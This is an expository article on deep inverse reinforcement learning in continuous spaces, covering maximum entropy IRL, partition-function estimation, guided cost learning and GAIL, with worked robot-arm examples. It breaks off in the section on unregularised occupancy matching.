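# Deep inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces, and why it needs many demonstrations

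## Inferring a cost function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert performing a task from start to finish. The output is a cost function, which gives every situation and action a number that the expert presumably tries to keep low. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from a known cost function and searching, usually by trial and error, for behaviour that keeps the total cost low. Many papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed, so the two formulations are equivalent.

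The idea comes from two fields. Control engineers call it inverse optimal control and trace it to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964, while Stuart Russell proposed the machine learning version, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, judge that the two have since merged and that their names are now nearly interchangeable. Researchers have used the methods to predict drivers' routes, study how people walk, and teach robots tasks that are easier to show than to specify.

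Deep IRL represents the cost as a neural network that takes in raw measurements, such as joint angles and motor torques, so it requires very few assumptions about what the expert cares about. Critics often complain that it needs a great many demonstrations and that nobody can interpret the cost it produces.

### The decision problem

A robot arm with seven joints might have to carry a cup from a table to a shelf, past a vase between them. The standard formal model for such a task is the Markov decision process. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) uses a version for continuous problems that has six parts: states, actions, dynamics, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a cost.

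The state x contains everything about the arm that affects what happens next, here seven joint angles and seven joint velocities, or fourteen numbers. The action a is the set of seven torques that the motors apply. Both are continuous, meaning that their components can take any value in a range, so the possible states cannot all be listed as they can for a board game. The dynamics give the probability distribution over next states, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given those two, earlier states and actions do not affect the next state. A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a demonstration is a trajectory produced by the expert.

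The cost c(x, a) attaches a number to each step, and the quantity to minimise is the expected discounted total:

V(π) = E[ c(x₀, a₀) + γ c(x₁, a₁) + γ² c(x₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later costs. At γ = 0.99, a cost that the arm incurs a hundred steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For a task of fixed length, such as one reach to the shelf, γ can be 1.

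The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each set of state-action pairs, with later visits discounted by the same factor as later costs. Suppose the cup is always within ten centimetres of the vase at steps 10, 11 and 12 and at no other time. The occupancy of "near the vase" is then 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹¹ + 0.99¹², or about 2.69. The expected total cost of a policy is the integral of c against its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected total cost under every possible cost function. A learner can therefore match an expert's performance by matching its occupancy measure, without finding out what the expert was minimising.

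### Inferring the cost or copying the actions

Kamoutsi and colleagues define an IRL problem as a Markov decision process without its cost function, together with the expert's policy. A solution is any cost function under which that policy is optimal. In practice, the learner sees only a finite number of demonstrations of the policy. Many cost functions usually qualify, including the useless one that is zero everywhere, so every method needs a rule for choosing among them.

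Behavioural cloning learns a policy without inferring a cost. It fits the policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the target, for instance by minimising the squared difference between predicted and demonstrated torques. It needs no model of the dynamics and no practice runs. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe as a build-up of small errors. A slightly wrong torque takes the arm off the expert's path, into states with less training data, where the next error tends to be worse. One remedy is to run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in the states it reached, and retrain on the answers.

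*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the contrast between cloning and IRL as one between how an expert solves a task and why the expert acts that way. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate it with a driver crossing a city. Cloning can learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it offers little guidance at a junction the driver never visited. IRL might instead learn a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which applies anywhere. Similarly, if someone moves the vase, a policy cloned only from demonstrations with the vase in its old position has no basis for changing the arm's path, whereas a planner can use a cost on closeness to the vase to find a new one. But this works only if the learned cost depends on distance to the vase. A cost that penalises the region where the vase used to stand would fit the same demonstrations,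 but would make the arm avoid that region even after the vase was gone.

IRL is not always the better choice, even when enough computing power is available. Adams and colleagues report a comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin in which estimating the reward first made performance worse when the reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed the same, but IRL did better when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed.

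Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also interests people who want machines to serve human preferences. Arora and Doshi (2018) define IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, and people often act on preferences they could not write down as a formula.

### Costs built from chosen features

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They let each state have its own reward in small problems, and wrote the reward as a weighted sum of given functions of the state in large or infinite ones. Many rewards fit the observed policy, so they used linear programming to find the one that most sharply separates that policy from its alternatives.

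*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) models the cost as a weighted sum of features, which are measured quantities that a person chooses because they might matter. For the arm, these could be the distance the hand travels, closeness to the vase and the tilt of the cup. The cost is then c = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃, where the φ are the features and only the weights w are unknown. Abbeel and Ng used the example of highway driving, which both could do competently, though neither believed they could write down the weights for doing it well.

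Because the cost is linear in the features, the expected total cost of a policy is just w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals. If the learner's vector lies within a distance ε of the expert's, then the two policies differ in cost by at most ε, whatever the true weights are, so long as the weight vector has length at most 1. Matching the expert's average feature values is therefore enough to match the expert's performance. The algorithm runs as follows:

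1. Start with any policy and compute its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

When the procedure ends, some mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the expert's averages. The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure may not recover the expert's true reward.

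Even so, the learned weights were easy to interpret. In a simulated highway with fifteen features, one author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm reproduced every style from its single demonstration, as judged by eye. For the careful style, the learned reward had a weight of −0.077 on collisions, and its largest lane weight, 0.032, was on the right-hand lane, which the driver had tried to favor. For the style of hitting as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234.

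In Abbeel and Ng's other experiment, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with reward constant inside each of 64 large blocks, the method approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than direct copying needed. It needed so few because the features reduced the unknowns from 16,384, one per cell, to 64 weights. When Abbeel and Ng also specified which blocks carried any reward, the algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations. Someone has to supply that knowledge, though, and if the expert cares about something that no feature measures, the guarantee weakens in proportion to what is missing. A neural cost function removes the need for hand-chosen features, but it also loses the reduction in demonstrations that they provided.

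### The maximum entropy model

Matching feature averages leaves a gap. Many different mixtures of behaviour have the same averages, and real experts are inconsistent, so often no interesting cost makes every demonstration exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, filled it with a principle from statistics: among all the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's averages, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. When the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution has a simple form:

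p(trajectory) = exp(−cost of the trajectory) / Z

Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. A trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises but never reaches zero, so an occasional clumsy demonstration counts as a mistake and does not contradict the model.

Suppose the arm has just three ways to reach the shelf, and the cost is 1 per metre that the hand travels plus 2 per second spent near the vase.

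| Trajectory | Path length (m) | Time near vase (s) | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short arc around the vase | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.71 |
| Wide arc around the vase | 2.0 | 0 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.26 |
| Straight past the vase | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Here Z is about 0.52, and each probability is the entry in the exp(−cost) column divided by Z (the probabilities add to slightly more than one because of rounding). Adding 10 to all three costs doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between costs. Doubling the costs to 2, 4 and 8 doubles those differences and raises the probability of the short arc to 0.88, so the overall scale of the cost expresses how reliably the expert picks the best option.

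Learning the weights reverses this calculation. Suppose an expert demonstrates the task ten times, with seven short arcs, two wide arcs and one straight pass. The demonstrations average 1.18 metres in length and 0.16 seconds near the vase. Under the weights in the table, the model's averages are 1.25 metres and 0.06 seconds. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the model's average minus the demonstrated average, so the weight on length should go up a little and the weight on the vase should come down. Repeating this step leads to weights of about 1.25 on length and 1.37 on the vase, where the model gives the three trajectories probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and both averages match the demonstrations.

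If the expert had never passed close to the vase, the likelihood would keep rising as the vase weight grew, so no finite weight would maximize it. Ten such demonstrations would show that the expert avoids the vase, but they would put no upper limit on how much the expert minds it. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights, which makes the estimate finite but adds no evidence about the true weight.

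When the dynamics are random, for example because a robot's motors sometimes slip, a trajectory's probability depends on chance as well as the agent's choices. To account for this, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the probability of the outcomes, which they presented as an approximation for cases where randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem in other cases. Spreading probability over whole trajectories rewards randomness in the environment, and so favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The causal version, which Ziebart introduced later, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, and it gives the same result as the earlier version when the dynamics are deterministic.

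### Why Z is easy on a grid and hard for an arm

The model's averages run over every possible trajectory, so each learning step needs Z or something equivalent to it. On a grid of 10 by 10 cells with four moves and twenty steps, there are 4²⁰ paths from a given start, about 1.1 trillion. Nobody has to list them. Give every cell the value 1 at the final step, then work backwards with

Z(cell) = exp(−cost of the cell) × (sum of Z over the cells that the four moves lead to)

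After twenty sweeps, the value at the starting cell is the sum over all 1.1 trillion paths. Computing it takes only about 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 additions, because paths that meet in a cell have the same possible continuations, which the recursion evaluates once. A forward sweep then gives the expected number of visits to each cell, which determines the feature averages.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to the road network around Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 22 features such as road type and sharpness of turn. They trained it on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers and, for speed, considered only a class of reasonably good routes. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. A large state space is therefore not an obstacle in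 itself if the states are discrete and enumerable.

For the arm, the sum becomes an integral over all trajectories through a fourteen-dimensional space. Two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so they have no shared futures that the calculation could reuse. Dividing the space into cells restores shared futures but is impractical, since ten intervals for each angle and velocity make 10¹⁴ cells, and ten intervals is coarse for a robot holding a cup. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, note that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. *Diversity in Action* (2020), on inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, calls deriving the partition function the "most daunting task" of the maximum entropy approach in such spaces.

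Z does have an exact formula when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, because exp(−cost) is then Gaussian. Levine and Koltun used this to approximate Z more generally. Around each demonstration, they replaced the total cost with a quadratic that matched its slope and curvature with respect to the actions, then integrated the resulting Gaussian. The approximate likelihood is high when each demonstration lies at a sharply curved local minimum of the cost. The demonstrations therefore need to be only locally optimal, like those of a driver who takes every turn perfectly on an indirect route. But the approximation ignores trajectories far from the demonstrations, so a cost function can score just as well even if it gives some absurd, distant trajectory a lower cost. The deep methods grew out of the main alternative, which is to estimate Z from sampled trajectories.

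### Three meanings of sample efficiency

Papers on IRL often call a method sample-efficient, which can mean that it needs few demonstrations, few trial runs or little computation. The complaint that deep IRL needs many demonstrations is only about the number of recorded expert trajectories. For the arm, this is the number of times a person has to guide the cup to the shelf.

Trial runs are the learner's own attempts, on the real robot or in a simulator. Basic behavioural cloning needs none, but most IRL methods need many because they use reinforcement learning to find out what behaviour a candidate cost leads to. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say reinforcement learning needs thousands or even millions of steps. On a real arm, these runs take time and break objects such as vases, whereas in a good simulator they mostly take computer time.

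The older literature often criticises IRL methods for the computation they require. Levine and Koltun point out that most earlier methods solved the full forward problem, from cost to best behaviour, in every round of learning, so inferring a cost took far more computation than acting on one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) describes most such methods as computationally infeasible for large practical problems. Kamoutsi and colleagues give this burden as a main reason why IRL in continuous spaces remains largely unexplored, since even a single forward problem there is hard to solve.

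A method can be frugal on one count and extravagant on another. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used one demonstration per style and thirty rounds of learning, with a reinforcement learning problem to solve in each. Their theory keeps the two apart as well. With k features and a permitted failure probability δ, it suffices to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, while a separate theorem limits the number of rounds. They remark that their interest was in how often an expert must demonstrate a task, and on the grid they gave the algorithm an exact solver.

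*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) presents a maximum entropy method for continuous spaces that "does not need a large sample set". These samples are trajectories that the algorithm generates by solving optimal control problems, and it uses them to estimate the partition function. Using a small set speeds up learning, but the size of the set does not indicate how many demonstrations the expert has to provide.

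## Training a neural cost by sampling trajectories

Guided cost learning, the algorithm that brought neural cost functions to real robot arms, grew out of separate efforts to avoid computing the partition function Z exactly and to make the cost more flexible than a weighted sum of features.

### Earlier steps

The quadratic approximation that Levine and Koltun used to avoid computing Z has an explicit form. Let g be the slope of a trajectory's total cost with respect to its actions, H the matrix of curvatures, and d the number of action values. In terms of costs, their approximate log-likelihood of a demonstration is

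log p ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π

Under the quadratic approximation, the expert could have lowered the cost by a further ½ gᵀH⁻¹g by adjusting the actions, so the likelihood drops when a demonstration is not at a local minimum. The term ½ log det H raises the likelihood when the minimum is sharp. Without it, a completely flat cost would fit the demonstrations as well as any other.

If a single torque u has cost ½k(u − m)² and an expert's torques scatter around m with a standard deviation of 0.1, the likelihood is highest at k = 1/0.1² = 100. A steadier expert would give a larger k, so the method uses how rarely a deviation happens to infer how much the expert minds it.

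Both g and H depend on how each action changes every later state, so calculating them requires the dynamics. Levine and Koltun assumed that the dynamics were known and deterministic. They linearised them along the demonstration, which made computing time grow linearly with the length of the trajectory instead of cubically. They learned costs for simulated arms with up to eight joints, which have sixteen state dimensions, whereas the grid that Ziebart's method needed became intractable beyond two joints. Their features had to be differentiable, so the method is poorly suited to a cost that jumps at the edge of a region.

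The other line of work made the cost itself more flexible. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The correlation between the rewards of two states with feature values x and x′ is governed by a kernel:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

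The algorithm learns the relevance λᵢ of each feature along with the rewards, and a feature with λᵢ = 0 has no effect. In one test, the driver went as fast as possible but avoided going more than twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. A Gaussian process can express that rule, but a weighted sum of speed and distance cannot, because whether speed is good depends on the distance to the police. But someone has to supply the features, and the algorithm has to solve a decision problem over discrete states at every step of learning.

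Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a neural network in place of the Gaussian process. Their gradient follows from the chain rule. If L is the log-likelihood, r(s) the reward of state s and θ the weights of the network, then

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

Each round of training runs the network to get a reward for every state, solves for the policy those rewards imply, and steps that policy forward in time to find how often it visits each state. It then subtracts these expected visits from the demonstrated ones and passes the difference back through the network. Suppose the demonstrations enter a cell near the vase 0.1 times on average, while the current model predicts 0.4. The error signal for that cell is −0.3, so training adjusts the weights to lower the reward there, using backpropagation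 to compute how each weight affects it. The rewards of cells with similar inputs change too, since the same weights produce all the rewards.

Ziebart's gradient is the special case of a network with a single linear layer. The deep version is just as exact, but it still relies on dynamic programming to compute the expected visits to each state. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested it only on small grid worlds, and the convolutional layers that replace hand-made spatial features require the states to form a regular grid.

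### Estimating Z from samples

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the neural network but gave up the grid. Their starting point is the maximum entropy model, p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z, where τ is a trajectory and c(τ) its total cost. For N demonstrations τᵢ, the average negative log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(τᵢ) + log Z

From here on L is a loss, so training makes it smaller. Lowering the cost of the demonstrations reduces the average, but it also increases Z. Since only differences between costs matter, the network can make progress only by making the demonstrations cheap relative to the alternatives. Differentiating log Z gives minus the average of dc/dθ over the model's own trajectories, so the gradient is

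dL/dθ = (average of dc/dθ over the demonstrations) − (average of dc/dθ over trajectories from p)

This has the same form as the difference in visits, with whole trajectories in place of grid cells. The difficulty is that nobody can list the trajectories in p or draw from it directly. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from some other distribution q and correcting for the difference:

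Z = ∫ exp(−c(τ)) dτ = E_q[ exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ) ] ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q(τ) stops a trajectory from counting for more just because q produces it often. In the gradient, each demonstration has weight 1/N and each sample has weight −wⱼ/Σw. Backpropagation needs only these weights, so the cost can be any differentiable network.

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this estimate of Z is unbiased as long as q gives every trajectory a positive probability. But the loss uses log Z, and because the logarithm is concave, the log of the estimate is too low on average. The error is small when the weights are similar and large when one or two samples have nearly all the weight.

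The estimate of Z therefore depends heavily on q. The ideal q is proportional to exp(−c), which makes all the weights equal, so even one sample would give Z exactly. But sampling from that distribution requires already knowing how to behave well under the current cost. Earlier methods drew samples uniformly or from near the demonstrations. In the robot experiments of Finn and colleagues, an arm with seven joints ran for 100 steps, so each trajectory contained 700 torque values. Random values almost never produce a competent movement, and samples near the demonstrations cannot show whether the cost is low elsewhere.

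### The loop between cost and policy

Guided cost learning trains q as it goes, using reinforcement learning on the current cost. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one that roughly tracks the average demonstration.
2. Run it on the robot and add the resulting trajectories to the stored samples.
3. Update the cost network by gradient descent, using batches of demonstrations and stored samples.
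4. Improve the controller a little under the new cost, then go back to step 2.

The output is both a cost function and a controller. In the simulated experiments, each round used five new trajectories.

For step 4, Finn and colleagues fitted a separate linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the latest samples, then computed the best controller for those models. Because the models are accurate only near the sampled trajectories, the method limits how far the controller can move in one round. This limit also keeps the controller from being optimized too closely for an early, poor cost. The information about the dynamics comes entirely from running the robot, so nobody has to specify them by hand.

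The controller does not simply minimise the expected cost. Its objective is

E_q[c(τ)] − entropy of q

and the distribution that minimises this is exactly exp(−c)/Z, the ideal one for sampling. Without the entropy term, the controller would settle on the single cheapest trajectory and reveal nothing about the others. Finn and colleagues checked this with a simulated point mass whose true trajectory distribution they knew. With the entropy term and the importance weights, the algorithm approximately recovered both the mean and the variance of that distribution. Without the entropy term the variance fell to zero, and without the importance weights it came out much too large.

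Samples accumulate over many rounds, each with a different controller. To compute a trajectory's weight, the algorithm sets q(τ) to the average of the probability densities that all those controllers give the trajectory. It can therefore keep using old runs, which matters when every run takes time on a physical robot.

Guided cost learning takes only a small step towards solving the forward problem after each change to the cost. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that compares IRL with methods from economics, lists this as one of three innovations that let maximum entropy IRL handle continuous control, along with the neural cost and importance sampling. *rePIRL* (2026) applies the idea outside robotics. It trains a language model alongside a reward for its reasoning steps, and uses samples from the model to approximate Z.

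The loop also partly addresses the main weakness of Levine and Koltun's approximation, which ignores distant trajectories. If the network gives a low cost to an absurd movement, the controller will tend to move towards it. The next samples then include that movement, and the gradient raises its cost. But this works only for movements that the controller reaches. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) notes that when approximate inference cannot find a region, the model may wrongly leave it with a low energy, which here means a low cost. The controllers in guided cost learning produce a Gaussian spread around one average trajectory, so large parts of the space remain unsampled. Finn, Levine and Abbeel therefore describe the learned cost as local.

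### One gradient step

The arm again has three routes to the shelf, with current costs of 1, 2 and 4, and the ten demonstrations consist of seven short arcs, two wide arcs and one straight pass. This time the learner cannot list the routes. It has only eight trial runs from a controller that takes the short and wide arcs with probability 0.25 each and the straight route with probability 0.5. For simplicity, we assume the runs match those proportions exactly.

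| Route | Trial runs | Weight of each run, exp(−cost)/q | Share of total weight | Share of demonstrations | Gradient | Cost after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short arc | 2 | 1.472 | 0.705 | 0.7 | −0.005 | 1.005 |
| Wide arc | 2 | 0.541 | 0.260 | 0.2 | −0.060 | 2.060 |
| Straight past the vase | 4 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.1 | +0.065 | 3.935 |

The average weight of the eight runs is 0.52, which matches the exact value of Z. Half the runs went straight past the vase, but they account for only 3.5% of the total weight, because that route has a high cost under the current cost function and the controller takes it too often.

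The gradient for each route is its share of the demonstrations minus its share of the weight. Gradient descent moves each cost in the opposite direction, with a step size of 1. The expert took the straight route more often than the model predicts, so its cost falls, while the cost of the wide arc rises. The model's probabilities change from 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 to 0.713, 0.249 and 0.038, and the loss falls from 0.849 to 0.842. The controller then trains on the new costs, which shifts its runs away from the straight route and towards the short arc, and the weights in the next estimate of Z are more even.

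A real network cannot set three costs independently, because it uses the same weights to compute the cost of every state and action. Lowering the cost of the one straight pass will also lower the cost of other states near the vase, including some that no demonstration or trial run has visited. This could be useful generalisation or a mistake, depending on the network, and the demonstrations do not determine which.

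### Why the demonstrations join the sample batch

With a small batch of samples, the loss may have no minimum. There is about a 10% chance that none of eight runs of the controller above takes the short arc. Suppose that happens, and the network raises the costs of the other two routes by 10. Those routes make up three of the ten demonstrations, so the average demonstrated cost rises by 3. The cost of every sample in the batch rises by 10, so the estimate of log Z falls by 10. The loss therefore falls by 7, and another increase of 10 would lower it by 7 again. The exact Z would prevent this because it includes the short arc.

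The situation is worse for a real arm. A sampled trajectory through hundreds of dimensions almost never coincides with a demonstrated one, so a flexible network can usually tell the two groups apart and make the samples expensive without affecting the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues report that, with small batches, the loss frequently became unbounded in practice. Their remedy was to add the batch of demonstrations to the batch of samples. If a demonstration with cost c and weighting factor z is one of M trajectories in the estimate, then

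log Z ≥ log(z/M) − c

Lowering c now raises log Z, and raising the cost of everything else cannot reduce log Z below this bound. Finn, Christiano and colleagues explain the same step in terms of variance. The estimate of Z is unreliable when q misses low-cost trajectories. The demonstrations are known to have low cost, so including them supplies the most important trajectories that q may miss.

Adding demonstrations requires a value for q(τ), but nobody knows the distribution that a human demonstrator samples from, so Finn, Levine and Abbeel fitted a single Gaussian to all the demonstrations. This did little harm in their point-mass test, where the divergence from the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps, was 273 with the fitted density and 231 with the true density. But the demonstrations in that test came from simple Gaussian distributions. If people passed an obstacle on either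 side, a single Gaussian would be centred on the obstacle.

There are other ways to keep the loss from falling without limit. Mehrdad and colleagues define Z as a sum that always includes the demonstration, so the demonstration's modelled probability cannot exceed 1 and the loss cannot fall below zero. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) limits the cost to a fixed range, for example by clipping the network's output. It then replaces the loss with an upper bound that, apart from constants, is the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the samples. With this simpler loss, the network can update after every demonstration, but the loss is an approximation. If costs range over 10 units and q is uniform, the bound can exceed the sampled loss by up to 8.6, so the network that minimises one may not minimise the other.

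A floor also does not guarantee a sensible cost. When the network can separate demonstrations from samples, raising the cost of the samples still improves the training objective slightly, although the gain shrinks towards zero. The learned cost could therefore be low in narrow channels around the recorded trajectories and high everywhere else. New samples from the controller partly correct this, and any further correction depends on assumptions about what cost functions look like.

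### The assumptions that remain

The maximum entropy model assumes a nearly optimal expert whose mistakes are random, not systematic. If people who guide the arm by hand always swing it wide because the elbow is awkward to hold, the network will learn to assign a high cost to the direct path. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that relatively little work has addressed how to infer the rewards of people with limited rationality.

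The survey also describes how economists derive the same choice formula by assuming that people optimise perfectly but respond to random influences that the observer cannot see, and that these influences follow a particular distribution. Under this interpretation, the variation in demonstrations contains no mistakes. We cannot tell from the formula which interpretation is correct.

Gammelli and colleagues point out that the trajectory formula holds only for deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics, the outcome probabilities cancel in the importance weights, so the algorithm can still run without them. But it keeps the bias towards risky actions that the causal version avoids.

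The cost must also be a sum over time steps, with each term depending only on the current state and action. Such a cost cannot represent an expert who cares about the highest speed reached during the movement, since a maximum is not a sum. It also cannot represent an expert who wants to lift the cup only after checking that it is full, unless the state records whether the check has happened.

Within each step, Finn and colleagues did not let the network produce just any number. Their cost has the form

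c(x, u) = ‖A y + b‖² + w‖u‖²

where x is the state, u the torques, and y a set of 20 or 100 features that the network computes from x. Training adjusts the network, the matrix A and the vector b, about 3,000 parameters in the smallest simulated task and 16,000 in the largest. The squared output means that the state part of the cost is never negative and is lowest wherever A y comes closest to −b. This suits tasks that consist of reaching some target condition. The network also starts out as the identity function, so the initial cost is a quadratic in the raw state and training has to bend it into other shapes. Finn and colleagues found that this start improved generalisation, which suggests that a simple bowl was already a good guess for their tasks.

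The designer fixes the torque weight w, so the demonstrations cannot change it. In the maximum entropy model, w determines how much the torques vary as well as how much the expert dislikes effort. With no other costs, each torque under the model varies around zero with a variance of 1/(2w). If the expert's torques vary less than that, the state part of the cost has to account for the difference.

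The choice of inputs also matters. For placing a dish in a rack, the cost network received the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target slot, so the inputs already reflected the slot's importance. For pouring almonds into a cup, the network had to locate the cup from camera images, but a separate network first compressed each image into a few feature points. When Finn and colleagues tried learning directly from the pixels, they found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed".

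### Two rules about the shape of the cost

Finn and colleagues judged the usual penalty on large weights often insufficient for a neural cost, because equal changes to two parameters can have very different effects. They added two penalties on the cost itself. Writing cₜ for the cost of the state at time t, the first is

g_rate = Σₜ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

The penalty applies to both demonstrations and samples, and is zero when the cost changes at a constant rate. The sequence 10, 8, 6, 4 has no penalty, while 10, 10, 0, 10, 10 has a penalty of 100 + 400 + 100 = 600. The penalty therefore discourages isolated dips and spikes, which a network could otherwise use to memorise particular recorded states. A cost with isolated dips would also be hard to re-optimise, because it would give a new policy no direction for improvement until the policy happened to reach a dip. In simulation, the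 arm failed to insert a peg into a hole when the cost was trained without this penalty.

A steady rate could still mean a steady rise, so the other penalty concerns direction and applies only to demonstrations:

g_mono = Σₜ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]²

It is meant to make the cost fall as the expert approaches the goal, and Finn and colleagues describe it as encouraging a strict decrease. As printed, however, the formula penalises only increases of more than 1 per step. A rise from 5 to 5.5 has no penalty, and a rise from 5 to 8 has a penalty of 4. To enforce a decrease of at least 1 per step, the formula would need a plus sign before the 1.

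Both rules are reasonable for reaching, inserting and pouring, but they build in assumptions about the task. A walking robot repeats the same states and has no final goal that its cost should fall towards. The steady-rate penalty can also cause trouble in the example of the cup and the vase. If the expert's cost jumps whenever the hand comes near the vase, the penalty pushes the network to smooth out that jump on every sampled trajectory that passes close by, and the learned cost may blur the boundary the expert cares about.

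The claim that deep IRL makes very few assumptions is largely right about features but wrong about most of the rest. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes deep IRL as the alternative to specifying all features by hand, and in guided cost learning nobody has to decide in advance how positions and velocities combine into a cost. But the method assumes a particular kind of expert and a cost that adds up over time, and its designers chose the inputs, the squared form, the penalty on torque and how the cost should change along a trajectory. These choices contain some of the knowledge that older methods put into features, in a form that is more general but easier to overlook.

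## Adversarial methods and what they recover

Guided cost learning fits a cost and trains a controller on it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, noted that researchers often judge a learned cost only by how well the resulting policy imitates the expert, and they proposed learning the policy directly. Their method, usually called GAIL, trains two neural networks. One is a classifier D, which takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the learner and not the expert. The other is the learner's policy. Training repeats three steps:

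1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it produces.
2. Update D to separate these pairs from the demonstrated ones.
3. Treat log D(x, a) as the cost, improve the policy a little by reinforcement learning, and go back to step 1.

The cost log D is very negative for pairs that the classifier classifies as almost certainly the expert's, and close to zero for pairs it classifies as almost certainly the learner's. As the learner lowers its cost, it therefore becomes harder to tell apart from the expert. Generative adversarial networks use the same scheme to generate images.

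### IRL as occupancy matching

GAIL never sets out to infer what the expert wants, but Ho and Ermon derived it from IRL. Let ρ_π and ρ_E be the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, H(π) the entropy of the policy, and ψ(c) a regulariser, meaning a penalty on cost functions that the designer wants to discourage. Regularised maximum entropy IRL solves

max over c of { min over π of [ Σ ρ_π c − H(π) ] − Σ ρ_E c − ψ(c) }

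where the sums run over all state-action pairs. The solution is a cost under which the expert does well and every other policy does badly. Ho and Ermon proved that the maximum and minimum can change places. For a fixed policy, the problem that remains for the cost is

max over c of { Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) }

Mathematicians call this maximum the convex conjugate of ψ and write it ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E). It depends only on the mismatch between the two occupancy measures. Running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred cost therefore gives the same policy as solving

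min over π of { ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π) }

The choice of regulariser in the first formula determines how the last one measures the difference between learner and expert. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, uses this choice to introduce distances from optimal transport, which measure how far one distribution has to move to become another. Ho and Ermon's proof covers finite sets of states and actions, although they ran their experiments in continuous spaces.

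### No regulariser

When ψ is zero, the sum Σ(ρ_π − ρ_E)c can be increased without limit by raising the cost of any state-action pair the learner visits more often than the expert, or lowering the cost of any pair it visits less often. The maximum is finite only when the two occupancy measures are equal everywhere, so the learner has to match the expert exactly.

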